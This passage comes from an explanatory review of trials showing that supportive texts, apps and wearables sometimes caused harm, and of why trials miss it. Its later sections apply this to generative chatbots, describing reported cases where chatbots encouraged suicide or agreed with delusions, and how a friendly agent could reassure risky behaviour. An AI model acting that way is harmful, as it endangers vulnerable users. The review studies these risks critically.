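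But the figures could have another explanation. People may accept an invitation because they are getting worse, and give up on the course for the same reason, while those who decline may be recovering. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that the offer increased self-harm, but much weaker evidence about why.

Simon has also pointed to the team's lack of real-time feedback on how patients were receiving the messages. He argues that staff should not keep contacting a patient who finds the contact unhelpful. The course sent reminders to anyone overdue for a visit, whatever the reason.

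Others blame the way the researchers cut down the therapy. The Mental Elf article questions why they chose those four skills and whether the skills can work apart from the rest of the treatment. Psychiatric News' *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) reports that an editorial published with the trial argued that the delivery may have failed, rather than the therapy itself. Simon and Shortreed ask whether they "skipped a step" by going from intensive therapy with a few hundred motivated volunteers to a brief course for thousands of people who had not asked for it.

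An ethics board had ruled that the trial's interim safety checks could not include the outcomes of patients who actively refused a programme. Because these patients had the lowest risk, leaving them out made both programmes look more dangerous than they were. In the last check, in 2019, the analysts detected a possible increase in harm. When they added the refusers back in, the increase fell below the threshold for concern, so the safety board let enrolment continue to its planned end a few months later. The increase became statistically significant only in the final results. Shortreed concluded that interim checks should include everyone who was randomly assigned.

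SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* points out that all of these patients had access to specialist mental health care. The programmes might affect people without that care differently. A limited programme could do more good for people who have nothing else, or more harm if it disappoints them and they have nobody to turn to.

### Measuring drinks and exercise

Promillekoll is a free app from Systembolaget, Sweden's state-owned alcohol retailer, which has a mandate to limit the harm from drinking. Users enter each drink, and the app estimates their blood alcohol level. It warns them if a drink will take them above 0.06% and doesn't display values above 0.08%. Its designers expected that people would drink less if they could see the number rising.

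Gajecki, Berman and colleagues (2014), in *Mobile phone brief intervention applications for risky alcohol use among university students*, describe a trial with 1,929 Stockholm students who were already drinking at risky levels. They randomly assigned the students to Promillekoll, to no app, or to PartyPlanner, a web app of their own that also let people plan an evening's drinking. Seven weeks later, the students who had used Promillekoll reported drinking on 2.36 occasions a week, up from 2.24, while the control group's figure fell from 2.29 to 2.15. That is a difference of about one drinking occasion a month, and the increase seemed to come from the men. The total amount of alcohol the students drank did not change significantly.

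This is weak evidence of harm, because it comes from a per-protocol analysis of the 341 students who said they had used the app. There were no significant differences in an intention-to-treat analysis. The choice of analysis matters because the researchers told students to use the app when they were drinking, so those who went out more had more chances to use it. The per-protocol analysis excluded students who never opened the app but still included the control group's occasional drinkers. The researchers tried to adjust for how often people used the app, but that depends on how often they drink. However, about a third of the control group had tried Promillekoll before the trial, which could have hidden a real effect.

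Gajecki and colleagues speculated that users may have trusted the app to limit the harm from drinking, and so felt able to drink more often. This would be risk compensation, or taking more risk because one feels protected. They also wondered whether men had used the app to compete with one another, although the cap on the display would have undermined that competition.

A second trial strengthens the evidence of harm. Berman, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Smartphone Apps Targeting Hazardous Drinking Patterns among University Students*, tested revised versions of both apps with 2,166 students. This time Promillekoll did not significantly increase the number of drinking occasions, but after seven weeks 28% of that group were drinking more than the recommended weekly limit, compared with 24% of the control group (odds ratio 1.83, interval 1.02 to 2.99). This comparison was fairer than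 the earlier one because it included everyone who answered the follow-up, whether or not they had used the app. Heavy drinking had become less common in both groups, so the app seems to have slowed an improvement that was happening anyway.

Berman and colleagues also found benefits among students who were not drinking above the weekly limit. Those with Promillekoll had lower estimated blood alcohol than the controls for up to 20 weeks. However, the researchers selected these students by their drinking at week seven, when the app might already have had an effect. If Promillekoll led some students to drink above the limit, leaving them out would make the rest of its users look better.

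A Swiss app that also estimated blood alcohol did reduce drinking. In a 2023 trial of 1,770 students with unhealthy drinking habits, those given access to the app, Smaart, for a year reported 10% fewer drinks a week and 11% fewer heavy drinking days than those without it, according to BMJ Group's *Smartphone app may help heavy and binge drinkers to drink less*. The reduction was small, about half a drink a week, and was self-reported. But it suggests that a blood-alcohol estimate need not encourage drinking. Smaart also compared users' drinking with that of other people their age, let them set limits and had a tool for picking a sober driver. Any of these features could explain the different result, as could the longer trial or differences between Swiss and Swedish students.

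Technology also disappointed in the IDEA weight-loss trial, which Jakicic, Davis and colleagues describe in *Effect of Wearable Technology Combined With a Lifestyle Intervention* (*JAMA*, 2016). They enrolled 471 overweight or obese adults aged 18 to 35 in Pittsburgh. For six months everyone followed the same programme of dieting, exercise and weekly group meetings. After that, the meetings became less frequent, and everyone also got monthly phone calls and one or two texts a week. Half kept recording their own food and exercise, now on a website. The other half got an armband that measured their activity automatically, with software for recording food.

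The researchers had designed the trial to detect an extra loss of 2.3 kilograms with the armband. After two years, the armband group had lost 3.5 kilograms and the other group 5.9, so the armband group lost 2.4 kilograms less (interval 1.0 to 3.7, p = 0.002). The trial shows that adding a device to a programme that is already working can make the results worse. It is not evidence that texting causes weight gain, because both groups got texts.

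Part of the gap seems to have existed before anyone wore an armband. At six months, the group about to get the device had lost 8.4% of its body weight and the other group 9.4%. That difference was not statistically significant, but it accounts for about a third of the final gap between losses of 3.6% and 6.4%. A quarter of participants also had no final weight measurement, but estimating the missing weights still left a gap of two kilograms.

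The cause is unclear, because the trial found no significant difference between the groups in exercise, diet or fitness. Writing down their own exercise may help people keep going, and those with the armband no longer had to do it. People may also have rewarded themselves with food after seeing how many calories they had burned, a form of risk compensation. The trial's measurements don't directly support either explanation.

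### How careful designs went wrong

None of these programmes was carelessly designed. The safetxt team used an established model of behaviour change, ran focus groups with 82 young people and collected questionnaires from 100. SPOT drew on an evidence-based therapy, and experienced clinicians supervised the work. Promillekoll was based on research into how people's intentions affect their drinking, and its makers tested how easy it was to use. IDEA's researchers had evidence from short studies that wearable devices helped people lose weight.

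Further review would probably not have caught the problems, since nothing in safetxt's messages or SPOT's videos was obviously false or unkind. If these programmes did harm, it was through what people later did or felt, such as meeting a new partner or losing hope in treatment. Popularity did not indicate safety either. Students found Promillekoll easier to use than PartyPlanner, and far more used it (74% against 41%), but only Promillekoll showed signs of harm. However, PartyPlanner's results may look better than they should because many of its heavier drinkers did not complete the follow-up.

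A handful of bad results could arise by chance. If researchers ran 200 trials of programmes that had no effect, about five would show statistically significant harm. Safetxt's result was not statistically significant, and the first Promillekoll finding depended on a biased comparison. SPOT and IDEA are harder to dismiss because each found significant harm on the outcome its researchers had chosen in advance. Even if one or two of the four results are flukes, it would be unwise to assume that supportive messages are harmless.

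### Would a generative agent cause the same kinds of harm?

Safetxt is the most worrying precedent for a warm chatbot. Free and colleagues described its messages as "non-judgmental", and designers of generative agents often want a similar warmth, as BeFreeBot's did. If kindness about an infection can make people less careful, a generative agent may have a stronger effect than a text programme, because it can respond to the exact worry that is holding someone back. Researchers wrote all of Safetxt's messages in advance, including the extra texts users could request on particular topics. But a person who has just had chlamydia might ask an agent whether it is all right to see someone new this weekend, and the agent could reassure them about that date while they are deciding.

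The agent can also use that moment better, by being kind about the infection and, in the same reply, asking whether the person has finished treatment and suggesting a test or a condom. So the risk depends partly on whether it reliably adds practical advice to the sympathy. Making the agent colder would be a poor solution, because shame keeps some people away from testing and treatment. Free and colleagues still want to find ways of reducing stigma without increasing infections.

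Generative agents could also make risk compensation worse. Promillekoll gave its users a number and a warning, and its software capped the displayed level at 0.08%, however much they had drunk. What drinkers really want to know is whether one more will be fine, and a generative agent can answer that. A hedged but friendly answer might feel like permission. Designers can instruct an agent to refuse such questions, but an instruction is less dependable than a fixed limit in the software, as BeFreeBot's skipped introductions showed.

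The discouragement that may have caused harm in SPOT is harder to predict. An agent can ask whether an exercise helped and try something else if it didn't, which would give it some of the real-time feedback that Simon wanted. But if someone gives up and closes the app, the agent learns no more than SPOT's coaches did. People might also be more disappointed if the agent had seemed to understand them.

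The armband may have taken over a task that people benefit from doing themselves. An agent that can plan and record meals seems at least as likely to have this effect. It could be set up to make users do this work, but many people would presumably prefer an agent that did it for them.

All of this is reasoning by analogy, and testing it would take very large trials. The small, uncontrolled BeFree pilot could not have detected any of these harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as safetxt's, researchers would need about 14,000 people in two equal groups, or about 16,000 for a difference the size of SPOT's. A trial of a generative agent with a few hundred participants could miss harmful effects several times larger than these.

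## Why do so many trials report no harm?

Many trials report no harm because the researchers did not look for it, or did not publish what they found. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) identified 171 trials of mental health apps, of which only 55 (32%) reported adverse events. An adverse event is any unwanted health event during a trial, whether or not the intervention caused it. In any large group of people, some will fall ill, become more depressed or go into hospital within a few months, so researchers who report no such events probably did not record them.

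*Interventions for quitting vaping* covers three trials of text messages for people giving up vaping, with 1,953 participants in total. One team recorded enough adverse events among 379 people to compare the groups, and found no difference (relative risk 1.00, interval 0.70 to 1.44). The other two teams reported no adverse events among nearly 1,600 participants, although colds and headaches alone should have produced some.

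Reporting is improving. *Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps* (Linardon, Xie and colleagues, 2025) covered 176 trials of apps for depression and anxiety from 2011 to 2023. Fewer than 35% reported adverse events, but the odds of doing so rose by about 32% with each year of publication (interval 11% to 56%). At that pace the odds double every two and a half years, so recent trials probably report adverse events much more often than the average for the whole period.

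Researchers also seem to report on harm more often when they expect it, or when someone is there to notice it. In the 2024 review, reporting was more common in trials with people with schizophrenia and in trials of symptom-tracking apps. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2023) examined 23 completed trials from an international registry. Nine of 11 teams published a statement about adverse events when staff met participants in person, even briefly, compared with 6 of 12 when support was remote or absent. Automated texts and chatbots mostly run without staff, so harm from them is especially easy to miss.

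Seven of the 23 teams never mentioned adverse events in any document, seven reported that there had been none, and two considered them not applicable to their trial. Only six reported any. One team did not expect adverse events, relied on participants to report them, and found none. Some of the teams that reported no adverse events listed people's reasons for dropping out, and Gómez Bergin and colleagues thought some of those reasons were themselves adverse events, including serious ones.

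Taher, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, searched specifically for studies that addressed the safety of these programmes, yet 8 of the 23 they found had collected no data on it. According to *Patients prefer easy adverse event reporting*, many researchers still collect and report adverse events poorly, even though the CONSORT guidelines on what to publish about trials have covered harms since 2004 and that part was updated in 2022.

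Studies that count only dropouts miss participants who feel worse but carry on. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* covers 77 studies in which people with depression or bipolar disorder regularly recorded their mood. Only 15 reported adverse events, and they measured them by the number of people who dropped out. But recording symptoms can itself be unpleasant. *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health* lists anxiety about giving the "wrong" answer, greater awareness of symptoms, and guilt about missed entries, all of which a conscientious participant might feel without dropping out.

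### What counts as an adverse event

Most definitions of an adverse event come from drug trials. The protocol in *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of the Tankevirus and Grubl Mental Health Apps* defines one as an untoward medical occurrence in someone who has received a "medicinal intervention". The apps show educational videos about mental health. The researchers consider them safe but accept that users might feel some discomfort.

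A definition of adverse events made for drugs tends to pick up the events that drug trials record. *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy* describes a trial with socially anxious university students, in which the most common adverse events were fever and colds. Recording these is reasonable, because researchers can't know in advance everything an intervention might cause, but counting them doesn't show whether the self-help exercises made anyone more anxious. The team also recorded low mood and measured worsening symptoms separately.

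A British team testing an app for female veterans chose a more useful definition. *Cognitive–behavioural therapy smartphone app for low mood and worry management* defines an adverse event as any deterioration in a participant's mental state or behaviour. The researchers will flag anyone whose depression score moves from mild or moderate to severe, or who reports thoughts of suicide or self-harm on more than half of days. However, they check these scores only at weeks six and ten, so they might miss someone who got worse in week two and stopped answering.

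Researchers can look for harm properly in a trial of text messages. Välimäki, Hätönen and Adams (2012), in *Mobile.net*, planned to send texts about medicines and appointments to people leaving psychiatric hospitals in Finland. They did not expect the texts to cause serious adverse events, but they planned to ask every participant about new and serious health problems, collect reports from staff and relatives, and set up an independent safety committee. They would also take hospital admissions from national registers, which include people who stop answering researchers. The register data arrived a year late, however, so the committee could not use them to catch a problem early.

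Researchers who look for serious events among very ill people usually find them. *Digital Therapeutics for People with Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* found safety data in only 12 of 38 papers, and 10 of those 12 reported at least one adverse event. In the trial of SlowMo, a digital therapy for paranoia, there were 25 serious adverse events with the therapy and 26 with usual care. Because the two counts are so close, they give no sign that the therapy was dangerous, although 25 serious events would look alarming without a control group.

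### How many people get worse?

Deterioration is a worsening of symptoms beyond a preset threshold. Linardon and colleagues could pool deterioration rates from only 13 groups of app users. On average, 6.7% deteriorated (interval 4.3% to 10.1%). The odds of deterioration were, if anything, lower than in the control groups (odds ratio 0.79, interval 0.62 to 1.01). This is reassuring about the average user in these trials, because the interval almost rules out an increase. But these figures cover only trials whose researchers measured deterioration and published the result, and the rates varied between trials by more than chance would explain.

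The evidence on self-guided online therapy is stronger. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* pooled the individual records of 3,805 people. Clinically significant deterioration occurred in 5.8% of those who had the therapy and 9.1% of the control groups. If any worsening counts, the figures are 26.2% and 35.3%. The threshold therefore changes the rate about fourfold, although people who had the therapy deteriorated less often on both measures. A deterioration rate means little without its threshold and the rate in a control group.

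These are also net figures. Among 1,000 people, 58 would get significantly worse with the therapy and 91 without it, a difference of 33. The therapy might have protected 33 people and harmed nobody, or protected 53 and harmed 20. Both would produce the same totals, and researchers cannot tell which happened because they cannot observe how each person would have fared in the other group. A programme can therefore reduce deterioration overall and still harm some of its users.

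How a trial counts people who go missing can change how much harm it reports. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* found deterioration rates in only three studies of depression. In one of them, nobody who completed the study got significantly worse in either group. When the researchers counted missing people as having deteriorated, the rate was 11% with the online programme and still 0% without it. The 11% was only four people, who may have been well. But all the missing people had been using the programme, so the 0% rate among those who completed it was not good evidence of safety.

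### Thumb pain, car crashes and infections

The txt2stop and safetxt trials were designed to measure harm, but mainly harm from using a phone. Six months after smokers joined txt2stop, Free and colleagues asked about vehicle crashes and repetitive strain injury of the thumb, and found no evidence that the programme increased either.

These were sensible questions, but they didn't cover the most obvious risks of a stop-smoking programme. More than 90% of the people who received txt2stop did not achieve verified abstinence, after weeks of daily messages encouraging them to persevere. Some may have felt demoralised or become less willing to try again. The trial's listed outcomes did not include mood or confidence about a future attempt, so we can't tell from its clean safety record whether this happened.

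The safety outcomes in safetxt were crashes while driving and violence from a partner. Partner violence was a good choice because the texts encouraged people to tell partners about an infection. Free and colleagues found that 106 people in the safetxt group and 100 in the control group had a crash, while 103 in each group had experienced partner violence. The odds ratio for violence was 1.01, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.38. The trial found no sign of an increase in partner violence, but could not rule out a rise of about a third in the odds.

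The only sign of harm in safetxt was more reinfections, which the programme was supposed to reduce. Without laboratory tests and clinic records, the programme would have looked successful, because users reported more condom use and slightly greater confidence in using condoms correctly. In an earlier pilot with 200 participants, users had also found the texts acceptable and said that they changed their behaviour.

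Reviewing cases one at a time would not have revealed the problem either, because only a comparison of the two groups could have raised suspicion about the text messages. In many trials, a senior researcher or a committee judges whether each adverse event was related to the intervention. This works when a patient has an allergic reaction an hour after taking a tablet. But chlamydia is common among young people who have already had it, so no doctor examining a single reinfection would have blamed a text message.

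Safetxt had no data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts who examine results during a trial and can recommend stopping it. A committee would probably not have recommended stopping safetxt, because the difference in infections was not statistically significant even at the end. But it might have asked the researchers to plan for a rise in infections as well as the fall they had designed the trial to detect.

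### Are texts more dangerous than phone calls?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed heart disease programmes in *Comparative efficacy of digital health intervention delivery modalities on quality of life*. They found that the odds of an adverse event were 3.38 times as high with texts as with phone calls (interval 1.13 to 10.13). The safety analysis covered 34 trials and 7,107 patients. The adverse events were mostly unplanned hospital readmissions, major heart problems, severe irregular heartbeats and further surgery. Care after a heart attack is meant to prevent these events, so the analysis partly compares how well the programmes worked.

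None of the trials compared texts directly with calls. Zhang and colleagues used a network meta-analysis, which compares two treatments through something both have been tested against, here mainly usual care. Phone calls had an odds ratio of 0.31 against usual care (interval 0.11 to 0.90). Multiplying 0.31 by 3.38, the odds ratio for texts against calls, gives about 1.05 for texts against usual care, which is practically no difference. The analysis therefore suggests that calls prevented heart problems and texts did not, but it gives no good reason to think that texts caused them.

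Even the benefit of calls is uncertain. The review included only four trials of calls, in China and Brazil, and four of texts, in Australia and New Zealand, where usual care may have been quite different. Zhang and colleagues rated the overall certainty of their evidence as low or very low. They also describe the texts as one-way, but two of the four programmes accepted some replies, and in the largest a health counsellor monitored the replies.

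Zhang and colleagues suggest that texts may falsely reassure patients, who may believe that someone is monitoring them and wait too long to call for help. This is plausible, and it would matter for any automated service. But none of the text trials reported such a delay, and if false reassurance were common and dangerous, patients who received texts should have done worse than those who received usual care. The results are better evidence for having a nurse phone patients than for harm from false reassurance.

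### How large a trial needs to be

Suppose researchers look carefully for a serious event among *n* people and find none. If each person's risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which is the highest risk still reasonably compatible with seeing no events. For 100 people, that risk is 3%, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is just under 0.05.

An earlier version of *Interventions for quitting vaping* includes a trial in which none of 256 people had a serious adverse event. The true rate could still have been as high as about 1.2%. A 2026 trial of a generative therapy app had no serious events among 322 users, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.9%. At that rate, about 9,000 of every million users would have a serious event.

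Comparing two groups takes many more people. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number needed in each group is then approximately:

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two event rates, and 7.85 comes from choosing 80% power and a 5% significance level. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

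If a common event rises from 20% to 22%, the sum in the square brackets is 0.16 + 0.1716, or 0.3316, and the squared difference is 0.0004. A trial would need about 6,500 people per group, or 13,000 in all, to detect that rise reliably. Safetxt was very large for this field, with about 3,100 people per group, and it had at best an even chance of detecting it.

A rare event is harder still to detect, even if its rate doubles. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, researchers need about 23,500 people in each group, which would give them roughly 24 events in one group and 47 in the other. With 500 people per group, they would expect 0.5 events in one group and 1 in the other, and would most likely report that the intervention appeared safe.

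Pooling small trials can help, but only if researchers measure the same events in the same way and report them fully. A team with 200 participants can't establish whether its app doubles the risk of hospital admission. Combining 200 such trials might answer the question if every team published the number of admissions in both groups, even when that number was zero.

### Why trials of generative agents may miss harm

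Trials of generative agents have the same problems and are often shorter. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found short-term reductions in depression and anxiety with these chatbots, but no systematic monitoring of adverse events in the trials.

Short trials can miss even a large increase in risk. In SPOT, a trial of an online course for people with frequent suicidal thoughts, 3.1% of the usual-care group harmed themselves over 18 months. At a constant rate, that is about 0.16% in any four weeks. If researchers gave 300 such people a chatbot for four weeks and it doubled their risk, they would expect about one case, too few to distinguish from chance.

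Researchers also tend to keep high-risk people out of trials. Taher and colleagues found that this was the main way studies of digital mental health programmes limited risk. The German trial of MindDoc, a self-guided app that does not depend on a generative agent, is typical. In *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*, Kerber, Beintner and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,045 people with mild to moderate symptoms. They excluded anyone with severe symptoms, acute suicidality or a history of bipolar disorder, psychosis or substance use disorder, and gave those they excluded information about treatment.

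Screening protects people during the trial, and an ethics committee might well insist on it. But among those who stayed in the MindDoc trial, people with more severe symptoms at the start were more likely to deteriorate, so the people researchers exclude may be the most likely to get worse. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't screen its users this way, and someone in the middle of a psychotic episode can open it at any hour. A good safety record among screened volunteers doesn't necessarily apply to that person.

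Exclusions on a product's label are a weak substitute. Six of the programmes that Taher and colleagues reviewed were available to the public. All six listed who should and should not use them, but the reviewers found no evidence that anyone was continuing to check their safety.

### What news reports and lawsuits can show

Much of the public evidence about severe harm from generative agents comes from journalists and courts. Chung and colleagues searched Google News for reports of psychiatric crises linked to chatbots and found 71 articles about 36 cases. ChatGPT featured in 51 articles, and Character AI, a service whose chatbots play characters, featured in 10. Of the 61 articles with a clearly coded outcome, 35 described a death by suicide and 12 described a psychiatric hospital admission.

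These numbers describe news coverage and can't be read as rates of harm. The coded articles outnumber the cases, so a single widely reported death can count several times. Nineteen of 21 articles about minors concerned a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults aged 18 to 64. Teenagers may be more vulnerable, but journalists may also be more likely to cover a teenager's death than a teenager's recovery in hospital.

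Lawsuits affect which cases become public. Of the 45 articles for which the reviewers recorded information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A legal complaint gives journalists a named company, a clear story and often a transcript. It also presents only one side's case, and lawyers are more likely to take on a death than a month of worsening anxiety. Although the search went back to November 2022, every article it found was published between September 2025 and January 2026. That probably reflects the timing of lawsuits and Google's news ranking more than a sudden change in the chatbots.

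The articles relied most often on chat logs or screenshots (34 articles), followed by relatives' accounts (8) and legal complaints (7). Only one relied mainly on police or medical documents. More than half did not report whether the person had a history of mental illness, and only four of the 71 explicitly mentioned another possible explanation. This makes it hard to tell whether a chatbot started a crisis, made an existing one worse, or was what a desperate person happened to be using at the time.

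Still, case reports can establish some things that a small trial can't. A complete and authentic transcript shows what the agent wrote. If the agent encouraged someone to die, that is a serious failure even if many other users got good advice, and the company should fix it without waiting for a trial. A series of similar transcripts can also suggest how harm develops, for example when an agent repeatedly agrees with a delusion. Doctors have often first noticed rare side effects of drugs from case reports, and researchers can then look for those effects in larger groups.

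Case reports can't show how common the harm is, because they don't count everyone who used the agent. They also have no comparison group, so they can't show whether users fare worse than they would have without it. Suppose ten million people use a chatbot, and 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a given year anyway. Then 1,000 users will die by suicide that year even if the chatbot has no effect, and some of them will have discussed their despair with it. If the chatbot raised the risk by a tenth, there would be 1,100 deaths, and nobody could tell from news reports which 100 were the extra ones. If it lowered the risk by a tenth, there would still be 900 deaths to report, and a search for chatbot suicides would not find the 100 people who survived because of it.

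## Why do people stop, and does holding their attention help?

Most people who install a mental health app stop using it within two weeks. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) examined 93 popular Android apps, using data from a company that records phone use with people's consent. Among people who opened a typical app on the day they installed it, 3.9% opened it on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30. For a typical breathing-exercise app, the day-30 figure was zero. These figures understate how many people were still users, because someone who uses an app once a week has only a one-in-seven chance of being counted on a given day. But even if everyone who stayed used the app just once a week, only about 23% would have lasted a month.

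In *The Law of Attrition*, Eysenbach (2005) argued that losing many participants is normal for online health programmes, because people use them by choice and can easily stop. He distinguished disengagement, when people stop using a programme, from attrition, when they stop answering the researchers' questions. People who disengage often stop answering too. But a trial that pays for completed questionnaires can collect nearly complete data while hardly anyone uses the programme, in which case researchers learn little about the effects of regular use.

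In one study that Eysenbach describes, 58 patients could use a website to record their condition and write to clinicians. Sixteen were still using it after a year, eight after two years and four after three. From the first year on, half of the remaining users left each year. Several other programmes lost a roughly constant share of users at each step. Eysenbach suggested that if use fell steeply at first and then levelled off, it would instead mean that a programme had recruited many people it didn't suit and a few who would stay for a long time.

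People often use digital health programs much more in trials than in everyday life. Of the 19,607 people who found MoodGYM, an online course for depression, on the open web, only 97 (0.5%) completed all five modules, compared with 41 of 182 people (22.5%) in a trial. This may be partly because trial staff had contacted the participants. Baumel and colleagues add that trials often pay people to complete assessments and tend to recruit those who are keen on digital help. *Rates of Attrition and Dropout in App-Based Interventions for Chronic Disease* found a smaller gap, with average dropout of 49% in ordinary use and 40% in trials. Results varied so much between studies that this difference could be due to chance.

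The best recent summary is a meta-analysis of 79 trials of apps for depression and anxiety. According to Psychiatric News' *Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Uptake, Moderate Adherence* (2025), 92% of participants opened their app at least once, but only 62% did the minimum the researchers asked for. The 62% is probably too high, because only a quarter of the trials reported this figure, and researchers whose participants ignored the app had a reason to leave it out. About 19% of participants did not complete the assessment at the end of the trial. ConsultantLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* reports that this rose to 28% at later follow-ups. Trials with reminders or human contact tended to lose fewer participants, while points, badges and other game-like features did not seem to help.

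Disengagement is harder to see with text messages than with apps, because an app can record whether someone opened it, while a text programme can usually record only who replied. In Nudge, the American trial of refill reminders, 456 of the 6,948 patients who were sent texts replied "STOP" (6.6%), and more than half never replied. Some of the silent patients may have read every text, while others may have deleted them unread or never received them because the number was wrong. A low opt-out rate is therefore not good evidence that people are paying attention.

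### When more reminders do less

One reason people stop responding is habituation, the tendency to react less to something the more often it is repeated. *Mobile Phone Technologies Improve Adherence to Antiretroviral Treatment in a Resource-Limited Setting* (Pop-Eleches, Thirumurthy and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial of text reminders for about 430 adults who had recently started HIV treatment at a rural clinic in Kenya. Everyone received a phone and a pill bottle whose cap recorded each opening. About a third of the patients got no texts. The others got either a short text ("This is your reminder") or a longer one, which added "Be strong and courageous, we care about you". Half of those texted got their message every day and half once a week, for 48 weeks.

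Weekly texts seemed to help patients take their medication, but daily texts did not. According to *mHealth in Sub-Saharan Africa*, 53% of patients who got weekly texts took at least 90% of their doses, compared with 40% of the control group. The weekly group was also less likely to go more than 48 hours without treatment (81% against 90%). *Interventions to improve antiretroviral therapy adherence among adolescents* reports no significant difference between daily texts and no texts (p = 0.92). Encouraging words in the texts made no clear difference either.

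This single trial is not very strong evidence. The p-value for weekly texts was 0.03, and the researchers made several comparisons. aidsmap's *Weekly text messages improve HIV drug adherence in Kenya* points out that the texts may have prompted people to use the special bottle properly rather than take more tablets, and that nobody measured whether the virus was under control. Later trials of HIV texts have had mixed results, according to *Text Messaging for Improving ART Adherence No Effects After 1 Year*.

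Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more contact is better. A weekly text can't remind someone to take each daily tablet, so if it worked, it presumably did so by keeping the treatment in mind or showing that the clinic was still there. A daily text could do that too, unless patients had grown so used to it that they no longer noticed it, or found it so annoying that they ignored it.

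A micro-randomised trial randomises each prompt instead of each person, so it can show when a message stopped working, which comparing groups at the end of a year can't. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes one such trial, HeartSteps, which gave 37 adults an activity tracker for 42 days. Up to five times a day, the software randomly either suggested some activity, such as a short walk, or sent nothing. It also sent nothing if the person was already walking. The researchers could then compare the steps people took after a suggestion with the steps the same people took when none arrived.

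In the main analysis of HeartSteps, by Predrag Klasnja and colleagues, a suggestion initially increased steps over the next half hour by about two-thirds. The effect shrank over the weeks and averaged only 14% across the whole trial. People seem to have responded less to the suggestions themselves. A general loss of interest in walking can't fully explain the decline, because it would have reduced steps with or without a suggestion. *A Theory-Informed, Personalized mHealth Intervention for Adolescents (Mobile App for Physical Activity)*, a tiny pilot of another activity app, also found an increase in heart rate in its second week that had disappeared by the third.

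A generative agent can word every prompt differently, which might slow habituation. That will help more if people are tired of the wording than if they are tired of being interrupted. In the Kenyan trial, the frequency of the texts seemed to matter more than their content.

### Good and bad reasons for leaving

Some people leave because a programme takes too much effort. Eysenbach mentions that users of LinkMedica, a health website, liked it but soon stopped using it because it "did not fit into their everyday lives". Others are put off for reasons that more reminders won't fix. *Smartphone apps for mental health* (Almuqrin, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which participants worried about privacy and the lack of support from clinicians. Eysenbach also says that people who expect too much from a programme are more likely to give it up.

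People may also leave because they feel better. Only 58% of participants completed the week-six questionnaires in *Effectiveness of a Mobile App Intervention for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, a trial with university students. The researchers couldn't tell whether students in the app group stopped because of the questionnaires or because they no longer wanted or needed the app. Fewer people dropped out of the waiting-list group, perhaps because they had yet to receive the app. Completion rates for online programmes are therefore hard to interpret. In ordinary use they range from 0.5% to 28.6%, according to *Using Cluster Analysis to Explore Engagement and e-Attainment as Emergent Behavior*, but someone who learns a useful technique in the first module and never returns may have got the help they wanted.

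The people who most need help may be the first to leave. In *The Use and Effectiveness of Mobile Apps for Depression*, researchers assigned 420 people to one of two apps, and 243 (58%) never downloaded it. Among those who did use their app, people with worse depression or anxiety used it less. Use was just over a fifth lower when either score was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average participant and one with distinctly worse symptoms. But people whose symptoms interfered more with their daily lives used the apps 27% to 30% more. Perhaps disruption gives people a reason to seek help, while low mood and worry make it harder to keep using an app.

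A retention curve counts all these people together, so someone who has recovered looks the same as someone who has lost hope if both stop opening the app. They need opposite responses. Another reminder would slightly annoy the first person, but it might further discourage the second. Discouragement may have caused harm in SPOT, the trial of an online course for people with suicidal thoughts.

### Does replying make people healthier?

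Developers often treat use as a sign of benefit. Limbic, a London company, says its generative therapy app, Limbic Care, "has a more positive impact if used more often". The claim appears in Limbic's summary of *Generative AI-Enabled Therapy Support Tool Improves Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025), a study of therapy patients who decided for themselves how much to use the app. People who choose to use an app more may differ from those who use it less in many ways, such as how motivated or organised they are.

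The Nudge trial shows how misleading this can be. *Engagement With Text Messaging Improves Cardiovascular Medication Adherence* (Shore-Plavec, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) compared the 47% of patients who had replied to a text with those who never had. After adjusting for age, health and other characteristics, it found that the share of days in the year when patients had medicine available was 15.2 percentage points higher among those who had replied (interval 13.7 to 16.8). This looks like a large benefit, but the trial had found no clear improvement overall.

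But patients who texted "STOP" also did better than patients who didn't reply, by 9.6 points (interval 6.1 to 13.1). Asking for the texts to end can hardly have improved their medicine-taking. People who deal promptly with their messages probably deal promptly with their prescriptions too, and some may have opted out because they didn't need reminding. Other replies may have resulted from refills rather than caused them, since patients texted "DONE" when they had refilled a prescription.

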